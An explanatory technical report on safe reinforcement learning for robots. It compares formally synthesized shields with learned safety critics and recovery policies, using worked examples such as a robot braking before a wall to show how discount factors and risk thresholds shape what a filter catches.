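# Learned safety critics and recovery policies compared with formally synthesized shields

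## Reinforcement learning under safety constraints and the shields computed for it

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most reward by trying them and observing the results. Researchers use it to train controllers for robots and vehicles, but the program finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. One remedy is a filter that stops harmful actions before the robot or vehicle carries them out.

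Engineers can build a safety filter in two ways. If they have a formal specification (an exact statement of what must never happen) and a model of the environment, they can compute a synthesized shield, which comes with a proof. If they have no trustworthy model, they can train a neural network on recorded accidents to predict how risky each action is. This learned filter has the same structure as a shield but comes without a proof.

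### States, rewards and values

For example, a robot might drive in a straight line towards a wall. Its state, the reinforcement learning term for a description of its situation, consists of the number d of free cells left in front of the wall and its speed v in cells per step. In each step the robot takes an action, which changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 (never below zero), and then moves as many cells as its new speed.

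A transition probability is the chance of reaching a particular next state after taking a given action in a given state. For this robot, every transition probability is zero or one because the same action in the same state always has the same result. On a wet floor, braking might instead work with probability 0.9 and do nothing with probability 0.1.

After each step the learner receives a reward, a number that the designer chooses. Here it could be one point per cell covered. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The learner trains one policy, the task policy, to maximise the return, which is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of future rewards. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

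To choose well now, the learner needs an estimate of the return that each action will bring in the long run. That estimate is a value function. Q(s, a) stands for the expected return after action a in state s, if the policy picks every action from then on. The Bellman equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced, ties each value to the next one:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ the next state, a′ the action that the policy picks there, and E the average over the transition probabilities. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average discounted value of the state it leads to. The learner can use this relation without knowing the transition probabilities. After each step, it adds the reward it received to γ times its estimate for the next state, and moves its old estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards that sum. When there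 are too many states for a table, a neural network called a critic stores the estimates.

### Why trial and error is dangerous

The estimates improve only for actions that some agent has tried, so a learner has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A bad guess may lose a few points in a video game, but on a physical robot it can break a gripper or injure a bystander.

An agent can be penalized for every constraint violation, meaning any event that the designer has marked as unsafe, such as a collision or a toppled object, but the penalty comes only after the event. One crash is rarely enough to teach the agent to avoid the next one, because the mistake usually lies several steps earlier and the update above passes the penalty back one step at a time. The danger also continues after training. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe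 Reinforcement Learning* that even when an agent has stopped exploring and takes the best action it knows, there is no guarantee that this action is safe.

Offline data removes part of the problem because training on it causes no new accidents. It consists of transitions recorded before training began, each giving the state, action, reward, next state and whether a constraint was violated. The recordings can come from a person steering the robot, an older controller or a simulator. Online data, by contrast, comes from the learner's own actions during training. Offline data holds little information about situations that nobody recorded, and any violations it contains had to happen on the robot or in the simulator.

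### How a shield is synthesized

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues presented *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2018. Their method avoids both the accidents and the recordings by computing the filter before the learner takes its first step. In one of their examples, a learner opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. It tries to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

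Computing a shield starts from a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language that adds operators such as "always" and "in the next step" to ordinary logic. For the tank, the level must always stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. These are safety properties, meaning that any violation shows up within a finite stretch of behaviour. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because no finite record can refute it.

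An algorithm then translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one observation and one action per step. It stores only what the requirement depends on, such as how many seconds ago the valve closed. When a sequence of events breaks the requirement, the automaton enters an error state.

Safety violations must be prevented before they happen, so the computation also needs a safety abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that describes what can happen next. In the abstraction for the tank, between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open. The heater is left out. An abstraction may be coarse, and the real environment may have infinitely many states, but the abstraction must be conservative, which means that everything the real tank can do must also be possible in the abstraction.

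Combining the automaton with the abstraction gives a two-player game between the environment and the controller. In each round the environment supplies an observation and the controller responds with an action. The controller loses if the automaton ever reaches its error state. For the tank, this game has 602 states. Because the game treats the environment as an opponent, the designer does not need to know how likely each event is.

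In their 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues describe how to solve the game by working backwards from the set of unsafe states. The procedure adds to this set every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has some reply that leads into the set. It repeats this step until there are no new states to add. The running time grows linearly with the size of the game. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever. The permitted actions in each state are those that keep the game inside this region whatever the environment does.

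In the tank, the shield enforces two limits that the specification does not state. It blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres and raise the level from 94 to 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away in the three seconds after the valve closes. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before the edge.

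A shield can act at run time either before or after the learner chooses an action. A pre-emptive shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces the action only if it is forbidden. A post-posed shield works with any policy, including one that has finished training. But when it replaces an action, the reward comes from an action the learner did not choose. Alshiekh and colleagues allow the rejected action to receive either a penalty or the reward that its replacement earned. With either option, the shield has to stay on after training, since forbidden actions can remain part of the learned policy.

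In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested shielded training on a two-player version of Snake. Shielding improved performance during learning in every setting. In most experiments, however, the final policies behaved less safely than those from unshielded training, since a learner has little reason to avoid a bad action if it never experiences the consequences.

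Computing the shields took little time in the small problems of the 2017 paper. For a simulated car that circles a block, Alshiekh and colleagues synthesized the shield in 2 seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

### The test and the fallback

Control engineers had been building similar devices under other names. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) reviewed them together in *The Safety Filter* and argued that they share one structure. A monitor tests the proposed action, and an intervention replaces or modifies the action if it fails. Both rely on a fallback policy that keeps the system safe. This report treats the structure as two parts, a test and a fallback, plus a rule for passing control from one to the other.

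The test and the fallback depend on each other. A sound test accepts an action only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards. If the system starts in a state from which the fallback works, every accepted action and every step of the fallback leads to another such state, so the fallback always remains available. Even if the filter runs for hours without using the fallback, a poor one makes the test stricter, because fewer states count as safe.

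A synthesized shield checks whether a proposed action is on its list of permitted actions and, if not, can substitute any action from that list. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) pick the permitted action closest to the one the learner proposed, though they note that how to choose the best substitute is an open problem. In the learned version, a safety critic, which is a network that estimates risk, tests the proposed action, and a recovery policy supplies the fallback.

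### The braking robot

The shield for the robot in front of the wall is simple enough to work out by hand. The unsafe event is the robot moving more cells than are free.

The computation starts with the states in which the robot cannot avoid hitting the wall in the next step. A robot at speed v can slow to v − 1 at best, so these are the states in which v − 1 is greater than the distance d to the wall. The next round adds the states in which the robot hits the wall even if it brakes for two steps, where (v − 1) + (v − 2) is greater than d. Only braking needs checking, because any other choice leaves the robot both closer to the wall and faster. Each round adds one more term to the sum, until the robot's speed reaches zero and further terms add nothing. The full sum (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 equals v(v − 1)/2, so the winning region consists of the states in which v(v − 1)/2 is at most d.

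Now take an action that gives the new speed u. It moves the robot u cells, to a state with d − u free cells and speed u. That state lies in the winning region exactly when u(u − 1)/2 ≤ d − u. Moving u to the other side gives the shield's rule:

an action with new speed u is safe exactly when u(u + 1)/2 ≤ d

The left side is the distance the robot covers if it moves at speed u now and brakes in every later step. The robot needs 1 free cell at speed 1, 3 at speed 2, 15 at speed 5, and 55 at speed 10.

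Suppose the robot is 54 cells from the wall at speed 9 and the task policy proposes to accelerate. Stopping from speed 10 would take 55 cells, so the shield substitutes speed 9, which needs 45. The robot is then 45 cells away and may keep speed 9 for one more step. At 36 cells it has to drop to speed 8, and it must then brake at every step until it stops with no free cell left.

| Free cells d | Current speed v | Highest safe new speed u | Cells that u needs |
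|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 9 | 9 | 45 |
| 45 | 9 | 9 | 45 |
| 36 | 9 | 8 | 36 |
| 28 | 8 | 7 | 28 |

The example also shows how many steps ahead a test must check. A robot at speed 10 with 44 free cells has one cell too few to stop. If it brakes as hard as it can, it covers 9, 8, 7 cells and so on, and hits the wall in the ninth step at speed 1. A test that checked only eight steps ahead would miss the collision. Könighofer and colleagues' 2022 method checks a fixed number of steps, and they list among its limitations that the agent can end up in a situation where every available action is dangerous.

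Real filters use the same idea. Hsu and colleagues prove a version for a robot in an unmapped building. Their filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop within the space already known to be free. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) starts from a filter that measures how much room a vehicle would have left if it braked now and mixes in a braking command when this margin falls below a threshold.

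A coarser abstraction makes the shield stricter. Suppose the abstraction records distance only in blocks of ten cells (0 to 9, 10 to 19, and so on). The computation must then allow for the worst position in each block. Because it doesn't track where the robot is within a block, it must also allow for the robot slipping into the next block at every step, even at speed 1. Solving the game again with these blocks gives a maximum speed of 5 between 50 and 59 cells, where the exact rule permits 9 or 10, so the robot is still safe but slower than it needs to be. Corsi and colleagues describe the general trade-off, in which a finer grid gives a more permissive controller but requires more computation.

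### Shields that tolerate some risk

On the wet floor, the worst-case game gives a useless answer. If braking can fail at all, the opponent makes it fail every time, and the only safe robot is one that never moves. Probabilistic shields deal with this by using the transition probabilities. Let p(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of a constraint violation within h steps from state s. It equals 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere

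p(s, h) = minimum over actions a of the average of p(s′, h − 1) over the next states s′

with p(s, 0) = 0 for every state that is not unsafe. This has the form of the Bellman equation, with a probability of harm in place of reward and with no discount. The shield accepts an action if the average that belongs to it is at most a risk threshold ε. The limit of h steps is there because an event with a tiny chance in every step becomes nearly certain over an unlimited time.

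Könighofer and colleagues tested shielding in a 2025 article on a simulated delivery drone that the wind pushes off course with a probability of 5% per step. They looked 20 steps ahead and set the risk threshold ε to 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds produced fewer violations. The drones allowed some risk (ε = 0.03 and 0.05) learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one with ε = 0, which took a long detour around a building.

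### Where nobody has an abstraction

All the methods so far depend on a model that somebody wrote down. One difficulty is that the computation needed to build a shield in advance grows exponentially with the number of state and action variables. Hsu and colleagues put the limit for numerical solutions of general continuous systems at about six state variables. Abstraction helps a great deal, and Könighofer and colleagues reported in 2025 that current methods can handle environments with billions of states. Research on shields now also covers models with uncertain probabilities, as in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but that method also starts from a given finite safety abstraction.

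The problem is harder when no such abstraction exists. If the braking robot has a camera instead of a distance sensor, the rule u(u + 1)/2 ≤ d still holds, but the robot's inputs are now several thousand pixel values and d is not among them. Nobody can write down, for every picture, which pictures may follow when the robot speeds up. One could train a second network to read the distance from the image, but the shield would then be only as good as that network. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) point out that a shield can keep a system out of states labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other physical systems, likewise lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among the requirements for a working filter.

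Alshiekh and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the learner received only the screen image. The shield, which made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, read the depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator's memory, a source of information that a robot in a kitchen doesn't have.

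Contact between objects causes a different problem. Whether a cup slides or topples when a gripper pushes it depends on friction, how full the cup is and the exact point of contact. A designer could use an abstraction cautious enough to cover all these unknowns, but it would include toppling as a possible outcome of almost every push, so the shield would block almost all pushes.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for an approximate model of which actions are unsafe to be the main downside of their approach, and an unavoidable one. Learned filters do not avoid this need entirely, since they replace the hand-written model with examples. *Recovery RL* (2020) uses offline data to learn where constraint violations occur before the task policy begins to train. Its test problems include contact-rich manipulation and a physical robot that avoids obstacles by camera.

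## What a safety critic estimates

A probabilistic shield calculates the chance of a constraint violation from the transition probabilities. When those probabilities are unknown, a network can learn a similar number from recorded transitions, much as a task critic learns the expected return. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained such a network in *Learning to be Safe* and named the method SQRL, short for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning. *Recovery RL* adopted their critic and added a recovery policy. The filter compares the critic's output with a risk threshold as if it were a probability, but with the settings researchers use in practice, the output can differ greatly from the true chance of a violation.

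### The label, the equation and the loss

The critic learns from a label c, which is 1 if a state violates a constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Assigning this label only requires recognising a violation after it has happened. In the block-lifting tasks of *Recovery RL*, a block counted as toppled once it had tilted by 15 degrees. For the physical robot, the researchers trained a separate network to detect collisions from the robot's own readings.

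A classifier trained on these labels could recognise a crash but not warn of one. As Srinivasan and colleagues point out, the critic has to reason over future steps, so they train it with a Bellman equation:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[ Q_risk(s′, a′) ]

In a violating state, c is 1, so the second term vanishes and the value is 1. Both methods end the episode there, so nothing afterwards counts. In any other state, the value is the average value of the next state and action, multiplied by the risk discount γ_risk. If a violation is certain n moves ahead, the value is therefore γ_risk to the power n. With γ_risk = 1, the value would be the probability that a violation ever happens.

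Training turns this equation into a regression problem. Each recorded transition supplies a state, an action, a label and the next state. The algorithm draws an action a′ for the next state, looks up the estimate there and computes a target:

y = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · Q̄(s′, a′)

It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss ½ (Q_risk(s, a) − y)². If γ_risk is 0.8, the current estimate is 0.20 and the estimate for the next state is 0.40, then the target y is 0.32 and the loss is 0.0072. The adjustment raises the current estimate towards the target.

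The bar over Q̄ marks a target network, a slowly updated second copy of the critic that computes the targets. The states s and s′ are usually close neighbours, so a weight update that raises the estimate for one tends to raise it for the other too. If the critic computed its own targets, each update would also move the target. In *Recovery RL*, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the current weights at each update, or 0.02% in the manipulation tasks.

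*Recovery RL* also trains two safety critics and uses the larger of their risk estimates, whereas for task critics it uses the smaller of the two reward estimates. Both choices are pessimistic, since the harmful errors are overestimating reward and underestimating risk. Underestimating risk is a particular problem here because the recovery policy is trained to find the actions with the lowest predicted risk, so it will favor any action whose risk the critic has underestimated. With two critics, this happens only if both underestimate the risk of the same action.

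The critic trains for 10,000 steps on offline data before the task policy takes its first action. It then gets one update on 1,000 transitions after each action.

### How far ahead the warning reaches

The filter rejects an action when Q_risk exceeds the risk threshold ε. *Recovery RL* sets γ_risk to 0.8 and ε to 0.3 in Navigation 1, one of its test problems, where a point has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles.

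With the same settings, the filter would accept an action that makes the braking robot certain to crash. The robot is 54 cells from the wall at speed 9, and the task policy proposes speed 10. Stopping would then take 55 cells, so the robot will hit the wall by the tenth move, whatever it does afterwards. If it brakes as hard as it can, the exact value of the action is 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, which is below the threshold of 0.3. More training would not help, since 0.107 is the correct solution to the equation.

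A violation that is certain to happen in five moves has the value 0.328, and one that is certain to happen in six has the value 0.262. With these settings, the filter can therefore respond to an inevitable crash only when it is at most five moves away. By then the robot is moving at speed 6, is 14 cells from the wall, and needs 15 cells to stop.

The table below gives warning distances for other published settings, calculated the same way. The last column gives the largest risk per move that the filter would accept if the robot ran that risk on every move.

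| Settings | γ_risk | ε | Certain violation rejected at most | Constant risk per move that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Recovery RL*, Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 moves ahead | 10.7% |
| *Recovery RL*, Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 moves ahead | 13.5% |
| *Recovery RL*, Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 moves ahead | 17.6% |
| *Recovery RL*, physical robot with camera | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 moves ahead | 4.3% |
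| SQRL, default | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6 moves ahead | 4.8% |

*Recovery RL* tuned ε and γ_risk for each task to get the best ratio of successes to violations, so these thresholds do not reflect a judgment about acceptable risk. Whether a short warning is enough depends on the machine. In Navigation 1, each action shifts the point directly and no speed carries over to the next move, so the point can turn away at the last moment, and Recovery RL almost never violated a constraint there. The braking robot at speed 10 needs ten moves to stop, so with ε at 0.3 it would need a γ_risk of at least 0.89 to get the warning in time.

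Small risks that repeat cause a different problem. If every move carries a 1% chance of a violation, the value satisfies Q = 0.8 · (0.01 + 0.99 · Q), which gives 0.0385. This value never changes, so the filter accepts the action every time, and over 100 moves the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Srinivasan and colleagues exclude such cases from their safety proof by assuming that the probability of any transition into a failure state is either zero or above ε.

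Both results make sense if the discount is read as a chance that the episode ends, which is how *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) interprets a discounted safety value. If the episode stops after each move with probability 1 − γ_risk, for reasons unrelated to the task, the critic's value equals the probability that a violation happens before the stop. With γ_risk = 0.8, such an episode lasts five moves on average and has only a 10.7% chance of continuing past the tenth. The critic therefore estimates the risk of a much shorter task than the one the robot is performing.

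### Why researchers don't simply raise the discount

Raising γ_risk to 0.99 increases the value of the doomed acceleration to 0.904 and of the repeated 1% risk to 0.497, so the filter now rejects both at ε = 0.3.

But the repeated risk may come from something no action can avoid, such as wind. The table compares this risk with a violation that is certain to occur five moves ahead.

| γ_risk | Steady 1% risk per move | Certain violation in 5 moves |
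|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0385 | 0.328 |
| 0.95 | 0.160 | 0.774 |
| 0.99 | 0.497 | 0.951 |
| 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.995 |

At γ_risk = 0.8 the two values differ by a factor of more than eight, and at 0.999 they are nearly equal. With γ_risk = 0.99 and ε = 0.3, the filter would reject every action in every state, even the safest. A higher threshold would help, but the gap between the two values must still be larger than the network's errors. Those errors also grow as the discount approaches 1, because each target includes the estimate for the next state and mistakes are passed back over many more moves.

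*Recovery RL* plots this effect by mapping the pretrained critic over the navigation tasks at several discounts. As γ_risk rose, the predicted risk increased more gradually on the way to an obstacle, which gives an earlier warning. When γ_risk was too high, the predicted risk spread across the whole map, and safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

Setting γ_risk to exactly 1 also allows wrong estimates to persist. A parked robot stays in the same state, so its equation is Q = γ_risk · Q. The only solution is 0 when γ_risk is below 1, but every number is a solution when γ_risk is 1. If a network's initial estimate for the parked robot is 0.6, the equation then produces no error that would correct it. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids this discount by counting over a fixed number of steps.

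### Whose future the number describes

The equation also contains the next action a′, which depends on the policy that chooses it. The task policy could choose every action for the rest of the episode, or the recovery policy could take over immediately and keep control. In practice, the composite policy switches between the two according to the filter's decisions.

Suppose the braking robot's task policy always accelerates, as it might early in training if it has learned only that speed earns reward, and its recovery policy always brakes. At 54 cells, speed 9 is safe and speed 10 is not. With γ_risk = 0.8 and ε = 0.3 again, the exact values are as follows.

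| New speed at 54 cells | Task policy acts from then on | Composite policy acts | Recovery policy acts from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (needs 45 cells) | crash on move 5: 0.328, rejected | crash on move 8: 0.168, accepted | no crash: 0, accepted |
| 10 (needs 55 cells) | crash on move 5: 0.328, rejected | crash on move 10: 0.107, accepted | crash on move 10: 0.107, accepted |

If the task policy keeps controlling the robot, both speeds get the same value, because it accelerates into the wall either way. The filter then rejects a safe action because of what the task policy would do later.

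The composite column is odder, since the safe speed has a higher predicted risk than the unsafe one. After speed 9, the filter next accepts speed 10 at 45 cells, which leaves the robot ten cells too few to stop. After speed 10 at 54 cells, the filter rejects all further acceleration, so the robot brakes from then on. It is only one cell short of stopping in time and crashes two moves later than it does after speed 9.

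Only the recovery column ranks the two speeds correctly, and any threshold between 0 and 0.107 would separate them. It also matches the sound test described earlier, which accepts an action only if the fallback can still keep the system safe afterwards. The probabilistic shield likewise assumes that the safest available actions follow, because its formula for p(s, h) takes the minimum over actions at every later step.

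Srinivasan and colleagues defined their critic for the filtered policy, meaning the task policy restricted to actions that the critic accepts. (Their method, SQRL, has no recovery policy and draws a new action when it rejects one.) They did not use the unfiltered task policy because the recorded data includes runs by early, nearly random policies, and a critic trained on all of it would rate a cautious action as dangerous because reckless ones followed it. Early in training, however, the critic overestimated risk so much that it rejected most safe actions, so their implementation draws the a′ in the target from the unfiltered task policy. As a result, the target is computed as if the filter were off from the next action on, although the data comes from filtered runs.

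*Recovery RL* trains its critic to evaluate the composite policy, using the actions that policy took. Goodall and Belardinelli object that this can rule out more actions than necessary. Holding still may be harmless, but if the task policy will take risks afterwards, the composite policy's value counts those risks against holding still. They instead evaluate each action as if the recovery policy, which they call the backup policy, took over afterwards. The policies are easy to confuse, and their own paper describes Recovery RL's critic as evaluating the composite policy in one place and the task policy in another.

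### The circle in the composite version

The composite policy depends on the critic, because the critic determines which actions pass. If the critic also evaluates the composite policy, its estimates change the policy being evaluated, and sometimes no estimate is consistent with the policy it produces.

Suppose a gripper has to push a cup. Each push topples the cup with probability 0.2 and otherwise changes nothing. The recovery action, holding still, is harmless. If the filter accepts pushes, the gripper keeps pushing, and the value of a push satisfies Q = 0.8 · (0.2 + 0.8 · Q), where the first 0.8 is the discount factor and the second is the probability that the cup stays upright. This gives Q = 0.444, which is above the threshold of 0.3, so the filter should reject pushes. If the filter rejects pushes, a single push would be followed by holding still for good, and its value is 0.8 · 0.2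 = 0.16. This is below the threshold, so the filter should accept pushes.

Each assumption leads to a result that contradicts it. During training, the estimate would rise while the filter lets pushes through and fall while the filter blocks them, so the estimate would probably hover around the threshold and the robot would push intermittently.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, address the same circular dependence in a different design. They train a single policy to maximise a value capped by a safety critic, and the critic evaluates that same policy. A tiny change in the value can make the policy switch to a different action, which abruptly changes the correct safety estimate. Convergence is usually proved by showing that an update is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two different estimates closer together,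 but their analysis does not show this for the combined update. They therefore let the safety critic learn on a fast timescale and the policy's value on a slow one, so that the critic can adjust as the policy changes.

Evaluating the recovery policy removes the circular dependence, because the equation no longer contains the threshold or the task policy. But the value then measures only the risk of taking one action and following the recovery policy from then on. If holding still is harmless, an action with a 1% chance of a violation has the value 0.8 · 0.01 = 0.008. The filter accepts this action at every step, so the chance of a violation within 100 steps is again 63%. Goodall and Belardinelli address this by dividing a total risk budget among the steps.

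### Expected cost in constrained Markov decision processes

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses a different quantity, the expected total cost over an episode. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost, and the learner maximises the return while keeping the expected total cost within a budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say this formulation is among the most popular, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward.

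If the cost is 1 for each step in an unsafe state, the expected total cost is the average number of unsafe steps, which can differ widely from the chance of an accident. Suppose one policy enters an unsafe area in 1% of episodes and stays for 50 steps, while another enters it in half of all episodes and leaves after one step. Both have an expected cost of 0.5. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that with a suitably chosen cost, a limit on expected cost can guarantee a limit on the probability, but the two constraints are not equivalent.

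*Recovery RL* formulates its problem as a constrained Markov decision process, but its episodes end at the first violation. Each episode therefore has either 0 or 1 violations, and the undiscounted average is the probability of a violation. Wachi and colleagues give the general result that the probability of any violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, so a limit on the expected undiscounted count is a conservative limit on the probability. This no longer holds with a discount. For example, the braking robot has a discounted count of 0.107 and a crash probability of 1.

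Averaging over time also hides accidents. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the requirement to stay safe throughout with a limit on the average over all time steps, which it describes as necessary but not sufficient for safety. In the example with a 1% risk per move, a robot that returns to a safe state after each violation would be safe 99% of the time but would still have at least one accident in 63% of its 100-move runs.

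The budget also applies to the policy as a whole, averaged over all starting states. A policy that is safe in nine rooms and always crashes in the tenth stays within a budget of 0.1 if it starts in each room equally often. A safety critic assigns a value to each action in each state, so the filter can intervene in the tenth room.

### Reachability values and the worst moment

Control engineers often measure safety by the worst moment of a run. They define a safety margin g(s), which is positive in safe states and negative in failure states. The reachability value of a state is the lowest margin the system reaches from there, assuming the best possible control against the worst possible disturbance. If the value is zero or more, the system can stay safe from that state.

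For the braking robot, the margin can be the number of free cells. If the robot chooses speed 9 with 54 cells free and then brakes, it stops with 9 cells to spare, so the value is 9. If it chooses speed 10, it overshoots by one cell and the value is −1. The time until the crash doesn't affect the value, and the sign correctly marks speed 9 as safe and speed 10 as unsafe.

To learn this value from data, researchers need a discount here too. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that the undiscounted equation is not a contraction, so it does not give a suitable learning target, and credits the usual remedy to Fisac and colleagues. With the sign convention used here, their equation is

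V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), V(s′) }

This again treats 1 − γ as the chance that the episode ends now, in which case the present margin counts. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true worst margin, but for the braking robot γ must exceed 0.995 before the value is negative at the moment the robot makes its mistake. With γ = 0.8, the value of choosing speed 10 at 54 cells is about +28, because the large margins at the start outweigh the one-cell overshoot at the end. Along the braking path, the value turns negative only two moves before the crash, while the safety critic's warning comes five moves before it.

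A margin g that subtracted the stopping distance from the free cells would avoid this, because it would be negative as soon as the robot chose speed 10. But anyone who can write down that margin already knows the shield's rule for this robot. With only a camera, even the simpler margin may be unavailable. *Recovery RL* uses yes-or-no labels for a similar reason, since they are easier to provide than graded costs, and relies on the critic to indicate how close a violation is.

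## What replaces a rejected action

A safety critic only rates the risk of actions. When a rating exceeds the risk threshold, something else must supply an action, because a moving robot cannot skip a time step. This substitute action determines whether the robot escapes danger. It also complicates training, because the recorded outcome comes from an action that the task policy never proposed.

### Recovery RL step by step

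*Recovery RL* starts with offline transitions that show constraint violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the point at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. They then pretrained the safety critic and the recovery policy together. Each batch first updates the critic and then shifts the recovery policy towards actions with lower predicted risk. The task policy normally starts untrained, but in the block-lifting tasks the researchers pretrained its reward critic on 1,000 transitions of successful lifts.

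After pretraining, the algorithm keeps two replay buffers, which store transitions. The task buffer starts empty, and the recovery buffer starts with the offline data. Each step then runs as follows.

1. The task policy draws an action for the current state.
2. The safety critic estimates the risk of that action. If the estimate is at most ε, the action stands. Otherwise the recovery policy picks another one.
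3. The robot acts, and the algorithm records the next state, the reward and the violation label.
4. The task buffer receives the action that the task policy proposed, with the reward. The recovery buffer receives the action that the robot carried out, with the label.
5. The task policy trains on the task buffer. The critic and the recovery policy train on the recovery buffer.

Suppose a cleaning robot drives along a wall. At each step it can steer one cell closer to the wall, go straight, or steer one cell away, and it earns 10 points minus its new distance from the wall. Being nearer than 2 cells counts as a violation. The robot is 2 cells from the wall, and the task policy proposes steering closer. The critic's risk estimate is above the threshold, so the recovery policy steers away. The robot is then 3 cells from the wall and earns 7 points.

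The recovery buffer now holds the actual transition, in which steering away at a distance of 2 cells led to a distance of 3 cells without a violation. The task buffer holds a record in which steering closer led to a distance of 3 cells and 7 points. That record is physically false, but intentionally so, for reasons explained below.

Because the critic rates actions, the filter can intervene before the robot carries out a risky one. *Recovery RL* also describes a simpler variant whose critic rates only states, so its filter can intervene only after the robot has reached a risky state.

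### Where the substitute comes from

Researchers have tried several sources for the replacement action. These differ mostly in how much knowledge of the environment they require and whether they account for the task.

| Fallback | What it needs | Does the task reward play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| Draw again from the task policy | A safety critic | Yes, through the task policy's preferences |
| Compare every action on a list | A risk predictor and a short list of actions | Yes, unless no action passes |
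| Use a policy trained to minimise the critic | A safety critic and prior training | No |
| Plan with a learned model | A safety critic and a network that predicts the next state | No |
| Plan with a known model | An exact model and a simple backup policy | Yes |

Srinivasan and colleagues use the first option. Their method draws several candidate actions from the task policy, discards those whose predicted risk exceeds the threshold, and picks one of the rest, favouring actions the policy rated more likely. If none remain, the robot takes the candidate with the lowest predicted risk. They report that these fallback actions typically steady the robot but limit the reward it can collect for the rest of the episode.

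The weakness is that every candidate comes from the task policy. If that policy has learned to drive fast and gives hard braking a probability of 1%, then 20 draws include hard braking only 18% of the time. The safety proof has a related problem. It assumes that every non-failure state has an action leading to another non-failure state, which is false for the braking robot. At speed 3 with one free cell ahead, the robot has not crashed yet, but it will, because even braking moves it two cells. Most machines with momentum have states like this.

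*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the sampling problem by checking every action on a fixed list. In one test, the controller chooses insulin doses for simulated patients every three minutes, without information about meals. A network uses the recent history to predict the risk of a violation in the near future for each possible dose. The controller then chooses the dose with the highest value among those whose predicted risk is below a threshold.

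That value comes from several reward critics. The controller takes a weighted average of their highest and lowest estimates, giving the lowest a weight equal to the predicted risk. If the estimates range from 4 to 10, a dose with risk 0.1 gets a value of 9.4 and one with risk 0.5 gets 7. If no dose passes the threshold, the controller chooses the dose with the lowest risk.

Checking every action and choosing the one with the least predicted risk works for a short list of doses, but a robot arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint has ten million combinations to check. The short prediction horizon is a second limitation, because the action with the least risk over the next few steps can still lead to a state where failure is unavoidable.

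*Recovery RL* handles continuous actions by training a separate network as its recovery policy. Training adjusts the network's output to lower the safety critic's risk estimate, so the robot doesn't have to search for an action at run time. The network outputs a single action per state and gets no exploration bonus, because the researchers did not want the recovery policy to explore widely.

A policy trained this way favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates, and the problem grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Suppose every action has a true risk of 0.2 and the critic's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of 10 estimates will then be about 0.12 on average, and the lowest of 100 about 0.075. With ε at 0.1, the action with the lowest of 100 estimates would look acceptable even though it is no safer than the others. The last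 resorts in the two methods above also choose the lowest estimate, so they have the same problem. *Recovery RL*'s second critic reduces this effect but does not eliminate it.

The test and the fallback can also fail together. If the offline data contains no collisions with glass, the critic may rate driving into a glass door as harmless. The filter will then accept that action from the task policy, and the recovery policy may choose it to escape another hazard.

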